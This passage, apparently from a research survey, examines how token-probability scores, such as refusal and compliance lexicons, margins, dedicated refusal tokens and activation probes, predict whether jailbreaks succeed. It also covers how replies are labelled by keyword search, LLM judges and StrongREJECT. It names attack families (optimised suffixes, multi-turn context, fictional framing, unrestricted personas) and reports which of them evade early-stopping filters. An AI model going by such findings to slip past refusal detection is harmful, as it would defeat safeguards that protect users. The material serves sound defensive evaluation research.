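The scores above measure words that the model might write next. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead supply words and measure how well those words fit. They had noticed that models sometimes add a disclaimer after giving harmful help, and wanted to detect this tendency while the model was still writing its reply.

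Their method pauses at a checkpoint inside the reply, adds the words "Note that this is" to a copy of the text so far, and measures the probability of continuing with "illegal and unethical". If that phrase has n tokens d₁, …, dₙ, the score is

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(dᵢ | prompt, reply so far, "Note that this is", d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁)

L is the phrase's average negative log-probability per token, and a low value means the phrase fits well. Zhao and colleagues check L at a random 20% of the steps. If it falls below 2.0 at any of them (a geometric mean probability above about 0.14 per token), the system stops the reply and returns a fixed refusal.

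When Zhao and colleagues computed L only at the end of each reply from the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the values for harmful and harmless replies overlapped. The lowest value reached during the reply separated them much better, though some overlap remained. They therefore fine-tuned a copy of the model on replies labelled harmful or harmless, so that the disclaimer became more probable after harmful text and less probable after harmless text. In the finished system, the original model writes the reply and the fine-tuned copy scores it, so the score depends partly on this extra training. Because the score is computed from text already written, it can detect compliance during a reply but can't predict it from the prompt.

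### What access each score needs

Anyone running a model with published parameters can compute all these scores, but a commercial service may return only the finished text, or the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position.

| Score | Position | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| One token's probability | Start of reply | That token's probability |
| Refusal metric | Start of reply | Probabilities of the refusal set |
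| Compliance-refusal margin | Start of reply | Logits or log-probabilities of all lexicon tokens |
| Average margin, first refusal-led step | Several reply positions | The same lexicon values at each step |
| Entropy | Any | The whole distribution |
| Phrase probability | Checkpoints in the reply | Probabilities for text the researcher supplies; fine-tuning in the version by Zhao and colleagues |

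Park and colleagues tested how the margin changes when only the top k tokens are visible. On Llama-3.1-8B, they kept only the 20 highest logits at each step and recomputed the margin from the lexicon tokens among them. Only 2–3% of the refusal tokens and 1.5–2.6% of the compliance tokens remained. The truncated score did not track the original margin, with correlations from −0.12 to −0.01 across the three attacks. With 200 visible tokens, the correlation rose to 0.47 for the multi-turn attack but only 0.04 for optimised suffixes.

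The margin fails with a top-20 list because it averages over words that are usually improbable, and the list omits most of them. The refusal metric should be affected much less. If the 20 visible tokens account for 0.97 of the probability, any missing refusal tokens can add at most 0.03 to P_refusal. The margin would work with a service that reports the probability of any token on request.

### Choosing the words

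Park and colleagues wrote their lexicons by hand, with 26 refusal entries and 21 compliance entries. They fall into these groups:

| Lexicon | Kind of entry | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Inability or unwillingness | 13 | "I cannot", "I must decline" |
| Refusal | Apology | 4 | "Sorry", "Apologies" |
| Refusal | Rules | 5 | "policy", "guidelines" |
| Refusal | Harm | 4 | "illegal", "dangerous" |
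| Compliance | Agreement or introduction | 5 | "Sure", "Below is" |
| Compliance | Sequence | 6 | "Step 1", "Next" |
| Compliance | Type of document | 4 | "Tutorial", "Procedure" |
| Compliance | Direct instruction | 3 | "You can", "To do this" |
| Compliance | Thoroughness | 3 | "Detailed", "Complete" |

Many of these entries are unlikely to start a reply. "Policy" and "dangerous", for example, are more likely to appear in the middle of a refusal, so they are more useful for tracking a reply as it continues than for scoring its opening. Some entries are also ambiguous, since "Step 1" can appear in a harmless recipe and "illegal" can appear in a harmful answer.

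#### Spaces, word pieces and phrases

A lexicon lists words, but a model usually computes a separate logit for each version of a word, such as "Sorry", "sorry" and either one with a leading space. A score that counts the wrong version can miss most of the word's probability.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines a direction in Qwen3-1.7B's activations that accompanies declining to answer. The top ten tokens that this direction makes more likely are all versions of "as". The model declines here because it lacks knowledge, not because the request is harmful, so the result is not evidence about jailbreaks. But it shows that a single opening word can need many entries in a token list.

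Including every version is safe when a score adds up probabilities, since a rare version adds almost nothing, but it is riskier when a score averages logits, because the rare versions pull the mean down. Park and colleagues use only the ten highest logits, which leaves out many of the rare versions.

The margin also depends on how many of the highest logits are used from each lexicon. On the 60 multi-turn prompts to Llama, the average margin before the reply was +0.57 with five logits per lexicon, +1.45 with ten and +0.30 with fifty.

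Phrases are also difficult to score, because a next-token distribution has no entry for "Step 1" unless the tokenizer treats it as one token. Park and colleagues split each phrase into tokens and add them all to the lexicon, ignoring their order. The digit "1" can therefore count as compliance wherever it is likely to come next. If a tokenizer splits "can't" into "can" and "'t", then "can" could enter both lexicons, through "I can't" for refusal and "You can" for compliance. The researchers call this a deliberate simplification and recommend matching phrases in order in future work.

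The same 47 entries also produce different numbers of tokens in different models. Llama and Qwen each have 51 refusal tokens and 52 compliance tokens, while Mistral, which has a much smaller vocabulary, has 36 and 40. The ten highest logits therefore come from a larger pool in Llama than in Mistral, which is another reason not to compare raw margins between models.

#### Fixed lists and lists taken from the model

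A fixed list is easy to understand and to apply to many models, but it can miss the words that a particular model uses. Bach and colleagues measured this by replacing their usual refusal and compliance words with synonyms that the models rarely produced. On one model, Dream-7B, the AUROC for separating harmful from harmless requests fell from 0.989 to 0.827.

A list can instead come from the model's own behaviour, and the method of deriving it makes a large difference. Park and colleagues tried comparing the words in finished replies. For each word w that appeared at least five times, they calculated

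LOR(w) = log P(w | compliant replies) − log P(w | other replies)

and kept the 25 most extreme words on each side. The compliance list filled up with harmful subjects, such as "phishing" and "rootkit". The other list included "sleep", "cooking" and "solar", because the comparison group contained harmless replies as well as refusals. These words describe what the replies were about. They would be little help at the first token, when the model has not yet reached the subject.

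Bach and colleagues used the token probabilities a model assigns before it writes anything. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, ranked tokens by their average probability on each set, removed tokens that ranked highly on both, and kept the top ten from each list. In all three models they tested, the refusal list (from the harmful prompts) contained "sorry", "assist", "but", "'t" and "'m". A person writing the list by hand would probably have left out the last three, although they all appear in "I'm sorry, but I can't assist".

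For a jailbreak study, Bach and colleagues' approach is the better starting point because it selects words the model is likely to produce at the scored position. Ideally, the prompts used to build the list would include wrapped requests, since a wrapper can change how the model refuses.

#### The language of the reply

An English lexicon can miss refusals in another language. Bach and colleagues tested LLaDA-8B with 315 harmful and 315 harmless prompts in Chinese. The model refused 73% of the harmful prompts, but it used Chinese tokens that the English lexicon didn't contain. The English lexicon's AUROC was 0.796, compared with 0.937 on English prompts. A new lexicon derived from Chinese prompts raised the AUROC to 0.962.

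All the models that Bach and colleagues tested, including LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, are of a different kind from the others discussed so far. They are diffusion language models, which start with a reply made entirely of blanks and fill them in over many passes. The score is therefore different too. It adds up the probability of refusal tokens over all the blank positions and divides by the total for compliance tokens, before the model has filled in any of them:

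R₀ = Σᵢ P_ref,i / Σᵢ P_comp,i

The AUROC values also measure harmful intent, not jailbreak success. The result doesn't show how much a Chinese lexicon would improve jailbreak prediction in an ordinary language model, but the failure would have the same cause, which is that a score can't reflect a refusal whose words aren't in its lexicon.

### Where to read the score when a model reasons first

Some models write their reasoning first, then a fixed marker that ends it, then the answer. The first token these models produce is part of the reasoning, so a refusal score computed from that token measures how the reasoning begins, which may have little to do with whether the answer will be a refusal.

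Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, followed signs of refusal through the reasoning itself. They trained a probe on 256 examples to distinguish refusals from ordinary replies, using the activations at the last token. They then applied it at every position from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. The probe converts the activations h into a refusal score between 0 and 1:

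P(refusal | h) = σ(Wᵀh + b)

Here W and b are learned numbers, and σ is the function that turns log-odds back into a probability.

In models that performed badly on safety tests, the refusal score rose as the model processed a harmful request, stayed high through most of the reasoning, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, around the marker that closes the reasoning. The drop was larger in deeper layers. Safer models, including Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop, and in some cases the score rose at the end.

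The drop in the refusal score appears to affect the answer. Yin and colleagues found that some attention heads, which carry information between positions, lowered the score at this point. Disabling about 3% of the heads brought attack success rates below 10%.

These scores come from activations, so they don't show that token probabilities change in the same way. But they are a good reason to measure a token score at the first position after the closing marker, because a score taken midway through the reasoning could indicate refusal just before the model complies.

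The model must finish its reasoning before a score can be read at that position. Cutting the reasoning short and inserting the marker would give an earlier score, but when Yin and colleagues did this, the drop became smaller and the models refused more often. A score read this way may therefore underestimate how often the model would comply if it finished its reasoning.

### Models trained to produce a refusal token

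Developers can build the signal into the model, which avoids much of the guesswork about which words indicate refusal or compliance. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) added two special tokens to the vocabulary of Llama 3 8B, one meaning "refuse" and one meaning "respond". Every example reply in fine-tuning began with one of the two, so the model learned to produce the appropriate token first and then a matching reply.

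The score is the probability of the refuse token after the formatted prompt. A developer chooses a threshold T between 0 and 1, and the system starts the reply with the refuse token whenever

P(refuse token | prompt) > T

Lowering T makes the model refuse more often, without retraining. The researchers also trained a version with five refuse tokens for different reasons, including safety. This version can apply a threshold to one category without changing the others.

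A dedicated token has none of the ambiguity of "I", needs no lexicon and works the same way whatever words follow. It requires access to only one probability. But the method only works on models that have been trained to use the token.

Jain and colleagues warn that a model may not refuse even after it produces the refuse token, and they used a separate language model to judge the replies. They also note that the token's probability may be poorly calibrated, so a value of 0.7 need not mean that 70% of such prompts call for refusal. Their main test had 1,000 questions that the model should decline and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Many of the questions were unanswerable or incomplete rather than harmful, so the results don't establish how the token behaves under a jailbreak.

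The threshold also lets the score affect the behaviour it measures, because inserting the refuse token makes a refusal more likely. To test how well the probability predicts the model's own behaviour, a researcher would have to record the probability but let the model choose its first token as usual.

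## How do we know whether the model complied?

Researchers test a token score by comparing it with labels that record whether the model complied or refused in each reply. The comparison means little if the labels depend on the same words as the score. This can easily happen because the quickest way to label thousands of replies is to search them for phrases such as "Sorry" and "I can't".

### When the label repeats the score

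Suppose the token score is the probability that a reply opens with "Sorry", and a keyword label counts any reply containing "Sorry" as a refusal. Under greedy decoding, a probability above 0.5 guarantees that the reply opens with "Sorry" and is labeled a refusal, whatever follows. The score and the label then agree by definition, so their agreement is not evidence that the score predicts anything.

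Sampling weakens this link but does not remove it. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.9, about nine in ten sampled replies will open with it, and keyword matching will label all of them as refusals regardless of what follows.

Six invented replies, all produced by greedy decoding, show how large the effect can be:

| P("Sorry") | Reply | Keyword label | Label from content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | "Sorry", then declines | Refusal | Refusal |
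| 0.81 | "Sorry", then gives the harmful help | Refusal | Compliance |
| 0.66 | "Sorry", then declines | Refusal | Refusal |
| 0.30 | "Sure", then only warns of the dangers | Compliance | No compliance |
| 0.12 | "Here", then gives the harmful help | Compliance | Compliance |
| 0.04 | "Sure", then rambles without helping | Compliance | No compliance |

A low probability of "Sorry" is supposed to predict compliance. It ranks all nine pairs correctly under the keyword label, for an AUROC of 1, but only four of eight under the content label, for an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

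The problem is milder when the score uses only the ambiguous token "I". It is worse if the score also includes the next token, such as "cannot", and the keyword list contains "I cannot". A compliance-refusal margin has a similar problem if its refusal lexicon overlaps with the keyword list used to assign the label.

A sound test needs a judge that reads the whole reply and decides whether it contains the harmful help requested. The reply's opening may correlate strongly with that label. This would be a real finding, because a reply can open with agreement and then withhold the help, or open with a refusal and then give it.

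### Openings that mislead

Some replies open with a refusal and then comply. Kumar and Ahuja describe a jailbreak that asked the model to adopt an unrestricted persona. The reply opened with "I cannot fulfill your request", then switched to the persona and answered. A first-token score and a keyword label would both have wrongly indicated refusal.

In another of their examples, the wrapper asked for a set of texts with Roman numerals, so the reply opened with "I" and the harmful content came further down. The model's refusal of the plain request also opened with "I", but here the "I" was a numeral.

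Kumar and Ahuja also noticed that the HarmBench classifier, which supplied their labels, tended to mark some successful jailbreaks as harmless, but they don't say how often. If a refusal-like opening can also cause the classifier to make this mistake, some of the circularity remains even without a keyword list.

The opposite case, where a model opens agreeably and then refuses, seems to be rare, since Howard and colleagues found hardly any examples among thousands of refusals. Training models to recover from a harmful start could make it more common.

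Kumar and Ahuja measured how often the first word of a reply fails to distinguish refusal from compliance. For each of their pairs of refused requests and successful jailbreaks, they compared the first words of the two replies, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and spaces. The words matched in 102 of 1,018 pairs for Llama-3.1-8B (10.0%) and in 82 of 1,504 pairs for Gemma-2-2B (5.5%).

A few attack methods produced matches very often, but most rarely did. Kumar and Ahuja point out that researchers can therefore largely predict where a first-token test will fail. But an average over all attacks could hide a family of attacks on which the test almost always fails.

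The 10% figure comes from pairs of replies, a refusal without a wrapper and a success with one, so it doesn't show how often the first word would fail to predict jailbreak success. Predicting success means comparing wrapped prompts that worked with wrapped prompts that failed, and those replies might share a first word far more often. A score based on probabilities might still separate replies that share a first word. For example, two replies can both open with "I" when its probability was 0.99 in one and 0.50 in the other.

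### Empty jailbreaks

A model can also agree to a harmful request and then give the attacker nothing useful. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) re-examined a published claim that a translation attack succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. The paper that made the claim included part of a reply that appeared to give bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and read the full replies, they found no usable information about explosives.

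They built an evaluator that considers both whether the model refused and whether its answer was any good. A language model reads the request and the reply, records whether the reply is a refusal (1 for yes, 0 for no), and rates how specific and how convincing it is. Each rating runs from 1 to 5 and is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

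A refusal scores 0. A reply that agrees to help but gives no content also scores 0, because it gets the lowest rating for both specificity and convincingness. A reply rated 3 for specificity and 5 for convincingness has those ratings rescaled to 0.5 and 1, so it scores (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75.

Souly and colleagues compared several automatic evaluators with human judgment on 1,361 replies from four models, covering 17 attack methods. Five people rated how fully each jailbreak had worked, and the median rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, served as the reference.

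| Evaluator | Average score minus human score | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| Language model asked whether the reply refused | +0.354 | −0.291 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric version | +0.012 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned Gemma 2B | −0.023 | 0.900 |

The last column compares how each evaluator and the people ranked the 17 attack methods. Searching for refusal phrases overstated success by almost half the scale. Its correlation was negative, so the attacks it ranked as most effective tended to be ones that people considered less effective. Asking a language model whether the reply refused did only slightly better. Crude phrase matching was only part of the problem, because both evaluators counted any reply without a refusal as a success.

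Souly and colleagues designed the two StrongREJECT evaluators themselves, but the HarmBench classifier, built by another team, performed nearly as well. The size of the overstatement depends on the models tested, which are now old. Few of the attacks worked on the first three (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 70B), so Souly's team added a version of Mixtral trained to remove its safeguards.

The researchers attribute empty jailbreaks to a loss of ability in the models. In two further experiments, rewriting prompts with jailbreak methods significantly reduced the models' ability to respond to those prompts.

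The opening tokens of a response may show that a model is willing to answer, but the quality of the answer also depends on what the model knows and how much the jailbreak wrapper has disrupted it. A token score that predicted willingness perfectly could therefore still have a modest AUROC against a label based on useful content. Recording refusal and quality ratings separately would show which of the two the score had failed to predict.

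### An earlier warning from multiple-choice tests

Researchers had already found a mismatch between first tokens and full replies in multiple-choice tests. Many benchmarks compare the first-token probabilities of the option letters and count the most probable letter as the model's choice, without reading its written answer.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, checked whether the answer letter a model rated most probable matched the answer it wrote. They gave six chat models 414 survey questions about public issues, asking each question ten times with the options reordered. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the two answers disagreed in up to 66.2% of cases. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the rate was as low as 13.3%. Refusals caused much of the disagreement, but a considerable share had other causes, such as replies that opened with "Sure" before giving an answer.

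The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every question in one subject, moral scenarios, but the first-token method could still pick an answer to each because it compared only the option letters. A compliance-refusal margin has the same weakness when the model is about to open with a word in neither lexicon.

The wording of the prompt can also shift the first token more than it shifts the answer. When the prompt included an example that ended with "Answer: C", the most probable letter for Llama-2-70B-Chat was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were more evenly spread. A jailbreak wrapper that contains a sample reply might distort a token score in the same way.

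*Look at the Text* (2024) later found that written answers were more robust than first-token choices when researchers altered the prompts. The two were about equally robust only when they already matched, as they did in one tested model, Mistral. Neither study tested jailbreaks, and multiple-choice questions leave more room for the first token and the written answer to disagree than a choice between refusing and complying does. The studies are good evidence that first tokens can misrepresent replies, but their error rates shouldn't be applied to jailbreak prediction.

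### How far judges agree

Reading the whole reply avoids the circularity, but two judges can still label the same reply differently. Luo and colleagues collected replies from Llama-3.1-8B under seven attacks and had both Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3-14B label them. Four of the attacks show how much the success rates can differ:

| Attack family | Success rate, Llama Guard 3 | Success rate, Qwen3-14B |
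|---|---|---|
| Many random variations of a prompt | 94% | 26% |
| Repeated rewriting by a second model | 52% | 7% |
| Optimised suffix | 17% | 9% |
| Many example conversations | 18% | 18% |

The rewriting attack worked about half the time according to Llama Guard, but only one time in 14 according to Qwen3. Part of the gap may arise because several of the attacks used Llama Guard to guide their search for prompts. A search that keeps whatever one judge accepts tends to collect that judge's mistakes along with the real successes, so a second judge would find fewer successes.

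Matching success rates, as in the last row, don't guarantee that the judges agreed about individual replies. Cohen's kappa measures that agreement after allowing for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of replies on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

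In the main experiment by Luo and colleagues, Llama Guard labelled 27 of 100 replies from Llama as successes. Qwen3 labelled 14 of those 27 as successes, and none of the other replies. The two judges therefore agreed on 87 replies, an observed agreement of 0.87. Chance agreement is 0.27 × 0.14 + 0.73 × 0.86 = 0.67, which gives a kappa of 0.61.

Most of that agreement was on failures. Of the 27 replies that at least one judge called a success, the judges agreed on only 14. On Qwen2.5-7B, they agreed on 94% of replies but kappa was lower, at 0.55, because successes were so rare that the judges would often have agreed by chance. On Mistral-7B, they agreed on 66%, with a kappa of 0.39.

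Agreement fell further when Luo and colleagues added a third judge. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was between 0.21 and 0.30 across the attacks. This was partly because the third judge was unreliable. The team couldn't obtain the fine-tuned StrongREJECT evaluator, so they gave the published rubric to Gemma-2-9B, which marked about 30% of verbatim refusals as successes.

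In one case, the target model plainly declined to write a sexist email. Gemma labeled the reply a non-refusal and rated it 5 for convincing and 4 for specific, which gives a score of 0.875. The researchers excluded Gemma's labels from their statistical conclusions. Gemma was applying the published rubric, so these errors came from the model. A study that names its rubric but not its grading model omits much of what determines the label.

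The cutoff also makes the labels uncertain. About one in eight of Gemma's scores for harmful requests fell exactly on the 0.5 cutoff, so a slight change in the rule could reverse all of those labels.

More capable judges can also disagree with human annotators. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested several judges against a public safety dataset's annotations. GPT-5 flagged 99.6% of the replies annotated as unsafe, but also 41.4% of those annotated as safe. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 99.4% and 39.2%. The judges may have been too strict or the annotations too lenient, and we can't tell which from this comparison. A judge that the team trained for this purpose flagged only 5.8% of the replies annotated as safe. It matched this dataset's annotations much better, but it might not match another dataset's as well.

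A small set of hand-labelled replies can help researchers choose or train a judge. In Wang and colleagues' multiple-choice study, string matching correctly identified only 55% of the model's written answers. Mistral-7B reached 72% with four examples in its prompt and 96% after fine-tuning on 80 labelled replies. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they had no blinded human check of their automatic labels, so they can show that their judges disagree but not which one is right.

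### Compliance as a probability

Even a perfect judge can only label the reply it is given. A model that samples its words may refuse a prompt on one run and comply on the next, so it is more informative to ask how likely the model is to comply. Let R be a reply sampled for prompt x, and let J(R) be 1 if the judge labels it as compliance and 0 otherwise. The compliance probability is

c(x) = P(J(R) = 1 | x)

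and a researcher can estimate it from N sampled replies:

ĉ(x) = (1/N) Σ J(Rₙ), summed from n = 1 to N

Suppose a model has a 0.4 probability of complying with one prompt and a 0.1 probability of complying with another. If we sample and label one reply to each, the labels rank the prompts correctly only 36% of the time (0.4 × 0.9), tie 58% of the time, and reverse the order 6% of the time. Judged against these labels, a token score that always ranked the two prompts correctly would look much worse than it is. Greedy decoding removes the randomness, but it might produce a refusal for both prompts and hide the difference.

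Single replies can also exaggerate the differences between models. Luo and colleagues compared greedy replies from Llama, Mistral and Qwen to the same 100 wrapped prompts, and at least one model's outcome differed from the others on 64% of the prompts. They then sampled five replies per prompt from each model and shuffled the labels among the models to remove any real difference between them. Single draws from the shuffled labels still disagreed on 54% of prompts on average. Random variation alone would therefore produce about 85% of the original disagreement.

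Researchers who sample several replies to a prompt must also decide how to combine the labels. If the probability of compliance is 0.1, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five replies complies, but less than a 1% chance that most of them do. A study that counts any compliant reply could therefore label the prompt a success while a study that goes by the majority labels it a failure, and both would be correct by their own rules. The share of replies that comply keeps more information than either label.

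#### How many samples are enough?

Huang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B. They let the model write the first ten tokens of each reply, then sampled different continuations from that point and judged the resulting full replies. They compared estimates from smaller samples with the estimate from 128 continuations:

| Continuations | Typical error (root mean square) | Rank correlation | Decisions that changed |
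|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.101 | 0.856 | 5.6% |
| 16 | 0.071 | 0.920 | 3.6% |
| 32 | 0.046 | 0.960 | 2.8% |
| 64 | 0.025 | 0.988 | 0.8% |

The last column counts cases in which the smaller sample changed the verdict from safe to unsafe or the reverse. Huang and colleagues chose 16 continuations to balance accuracy against compute.

Sixteen samples may not be enough for a prediction made before the reply begins. If the model were equally likely to comply or not, an estimate from 16 samples would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 16) = 0.125. The error in the test was much smaller, which suggests that many replies were already likely to go one way after ten tokens. If those ten tokens aren't fixed, the opening can vary too, so researchers would probably need more samples to get the same precision.

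Researchers should also test a score against the probability of compliance at the point where they read the score. That probability is c(x) before the first token, but after ten tokens it is the probability of compliance given those ten tokens, which could be very different.

#### Harmful continuations behind a refusal

In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) tried to measure compliance that greedy decoding misses. They gave four models the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench without wrappers. Under greedy decoding, no reply counted as harmful.

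The researchers then built a tree of other possible replies. They kept at most the two most probable tokens at each step and stopped after eight tokens, which gives up to 2⁸ = 256 short continuations. Qwen2.5-7B judged which continuations were harmful, and the researchers added up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

The total was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B. All four models had a success rate of 0%, but their totals differed by a factor of up to about 100.

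Eight tokens leave little room for harmful help, so the judge was mostly labelling openings, and the total is closer to a token score than to a compliance probability. To compare the total with full replies, Kapoor and colleagues placed 30 of the requests in 18 wrappers and sampled 100 replies to each combination. The rank correlation between the total and the share of harmful replies ranged from 0.53 to 0.73 across models. The short tree captures part of what determines compliance but can't replace a label based on whole replies.

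The result for Mistral is also hard to reconcile with that of Luo and colleagues. Both teams gave Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 the 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests without wrappers and used greedy decoding. Kapoor and colleagues report no harmful replies, while Luo and colleagues report that 68% of replies were harmful. Differences in the judge, the chat template or the length of the replies could explain the gap. Until someone resolves it, Mistral is a weak example of a model whose refusals conceal a tendency to comply, because it may not have been refusing reliably.

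Repeated sampling can also make a model look more vulnerable than it is. Kapoor and colleagues separately counted the requests that drew at least one harmful reply across all 18 wrappers. The share was 100% for three of the four models and 76.7% for Llama. Each request was sampled 1,800 times, so even a compliance probability of 0.001 per reply would give an 83% chance of at least one harmful reply. If the model never complied, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a thousand would give the same chance of an apparent success. The share of all replies judged harmful is much less sensitive to such errors, since one wrong label among 1,800 changes it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

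## How well do token scores predict which jailbreaks succeed?

Token scores predict jailbreak success better than guessing does, but their accuracy varies widely between models and attacks. Park and colleagues measured it on the 720 harmful replies described earlier, which came from four mid-sized models under three families of attack. Llama Guard 3 labelled 285 replies as successes and 435 as failures. Pooling them all gave these results:

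| Score | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before the reply | 0.680 | 0.640–0.718 |
| Average margin, first three steps | 0.723 | 0.687–0.759 |
| Average margin, first five steps | 0.771 | 0.737–0.804 |
| Average margin, whole reply | 0.758 | 0.724–0.793 |
| First refusal-led step | 0.784 | 0.750–0.816 |
| Keyword baseline | 0.748 | 0.715–0.780 |

Only the first row is a prediction made before the model writes anything, and it is the least accurate. Accuracy improves over the first five steps of the reply.

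The keyword baseline searches the text for refusal phrases instead of using probabilities, and it comes close to the best scores. Replies are about 64 tokens long, but Park and colleagues don't say how much of each one the baseline searches. If it searches the whole reply, the margin does slightly better using only five steps, a small fraction of the text. If it searches only the opening, the probabilities add little to the words themselves.

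The margin predicts failure better than success. Its average over the whole reply was positive in 479 replies, and 263 of those (55%) were successes. Of the other 241 replies, 9% were successes.

Comparing compliance words with refusal words helps mainly once the reply has started. In a check on 11 of the 12 combinations of model and attack, the margin between the two lists' average logits, averaged over the whole reply, had an AUROC of 0.787, against 0.622 for refusal words alone and 0.518 for compliance words alone. Before the reply, the figures were 0.598, 0.580 and 0.505. The two averages rise and fall almost together, and subtracting one from the other removes that shared movement.

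Park and colleagues also trained a classifier on 13 features of the margin's path through the reply, which raised the AUROC to 0.826. They tested it on replies left out of training, but these came from the same 12 combinations as the training replies, so the figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would do on a new model or attack.

The choice of judge changes these numbers moderately. The AUROC for the first five steps was 0.820 with labels from GPT-4o and 0.752 with labels from the HarmBench classifier. Two of the researchers labelled 240 replies by hand, chosen to include many on which the automatic judges had disagreed, and called 108 of them ambiguous or partial. Llama Guard matched the human label on 102 of the 132 clearer replies, so some of the token scores' apparent errors may be labelling mistakes by the judge.

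### What the pooled figure hides

The same scores look very different when each model and attack has its own AUROC:

| Model and attack | Successes out of 60 | Before the reply | First five steps | First refusal-led step | Keyword baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, suffix | 5 | 0.935 | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.855 |
| Llama, multi-turn | 3 | 0.924 | 0.918 | 0.614 | 0.649 |
| Llama, fictional | 33 | 0.699 | 0.750 | 0.799 | 0.825 |
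| Mistral, suffix | 34 | 0.745 | 0.827 | 0.705 | 0.693 |
| Mistral, multi-turn | 3 | 0.737 | 0.708 | 0.570 | 0.947 |
| Mistral, fictional | 48 | 0.542 | 0.634 | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| Qwen, suffix | 46 | 0.511 | 0.550 | 0.519 | 0.540 |
| Qwen, multi-turn | 24 | 0.536 | 0.520 | 0.685 | 0.500 |
| Qwen, fictional | 35 | 0.619 | 0.627 | 0.653 | 0.723 |
| Gemma, suffix | 20 | 0.723 | 0.693 | 0.629 | 0.725 |
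| Gemma, multi-turn | 11 | 0.700 | 0.696 | 0.528 | 0.510 |
| Gemma, fictional | 23 | 0.792 | 0.719 | 0.792 | 0.832 |
| Average | | 0.705 | 0.717 | 0.679 | 0.702 |

When Qwen is attacked with optimised suffixes, every score predicts success about as well as guessing. The lexicon may not be the cause, because entropy, which doesn't use it, also barely differed between the successful attacks and the harmful replies as a whole.

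The values above 0.9 in the two early columns all come from Llama combinations with only three or five successes, so they are very uncertain. Combinations with a more even split between successes and failures give a better idea of early accuracy. Llama under fictional framing had 33 successes and 27 failures, with an AUROC of 0.699 before the reply and 0.750 over the first five steps. Mistral under the suffix attack had 34 successes and 26 failures, with AUROCs of 0.745 and 0.827.

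Even these averages are slightly too high. Park and colleagues report each value in whichever direction makes it larger, so a score that ranks failures above successes still gets more than 0.5. A working filter has to fix the direction in advance. They seem to have flipped the value for Mistral under fictional framing, which the table gives as 0.542 before the reply. A separate table gives Mistral an average of 0.647 over the three attacks, which fits only if the fictional-framing value was 0.458.

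#### Why the two averages differ

The pooled AUROC compares every success with every failure, which makes 285 × 435 = 123,975 pairs. Only 7,541 of them, or 6%, contain two replies from the same model and attack. The other 94% differ in model, attack or both, such as a fictional-framing success on Mistral and a multi-turn failure on Llama. A score can rank many of those pairs correctly by reflecting which model and attack produced each reply, even if it can't distinguish successes from failures within the same model and attack.

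Suppose a score ignored the individual reply and gave every attempt the success rate of its combination of model and attack. Each Mistral reply under fictional framing would score 0.80, and each Llama reply under the multi-turn attack would score 0.05. Within any one combination, this score would do no better than chance, with an AUROC of exactly 0.5. But its pooled AUROC, calculated from the success counts above, would be 0.80, higher than that of any single token score that Park and colleagues tested.

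The imaginary score has an unfair advantage because it uses success rates that are known only after the test. The token scores also do better than chance within most combinations, so they contain some information about individual attempts. But a pooled AUROC of 0.784 can't show this by itself. The first refusal-led step produced that figure, the best pooled result, but has the worst average within combinations.

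Pooling can also make a score look worse. The average margin before the reply was 11.97 for Qwen under the multi-turn attack and 3.04 for Mistral under fictional framing, although the attack on Mistral succeeded twice as often. Ranking by raw margin therefore tends to put these two groups in the wrong order. This helps explain why the margin before the reply has a lower AUROC when pooled (0.680) than on average within combinations (0.705).

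The right average depends on how the score will be used. A developer protecting one model needs a score that works on that model, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to how well the score is likely to perform there. Differences between attacks might still help the developer, because real users would send a mixture of attacks.

The margin predicted Qwen's eventual behaviour poorly, but the model's activations contained additional information about the outcome. Park and colleagues trained classifiers on activations over the first five steps and compared them with the margin. For Qwen, the classifier's AUROC was 0.730 and the margin's was 0.574. For Llama, the margin did slightly better, with 0.883 against 0.855.

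### Stopping a reply early

A prediction made during the first few tokens could let a system stop a harmful reply before it contains anything useful. Park and colleagues tried this with a simple rule. If refusal words have not taken the lead within five steps, the system halts the reply and substitutes a standard refusal. The overall attack success rate fell from 39.6% to 13.1%, but the effect depended heavily on the attack:

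| Model | Optimised suffix | Multi-turn context | Fictional framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8.3% to 1.7% | 5.0%, unchanged | 55.0% to 8.3% |
| Mistral | 56.7% to 53.3% | 5.0%, unchanged | 80.0% to 0.0% |
| Qwen | 76.7% to 8.3% | 40.0%, unchanged | 58.3% to 5.0% |
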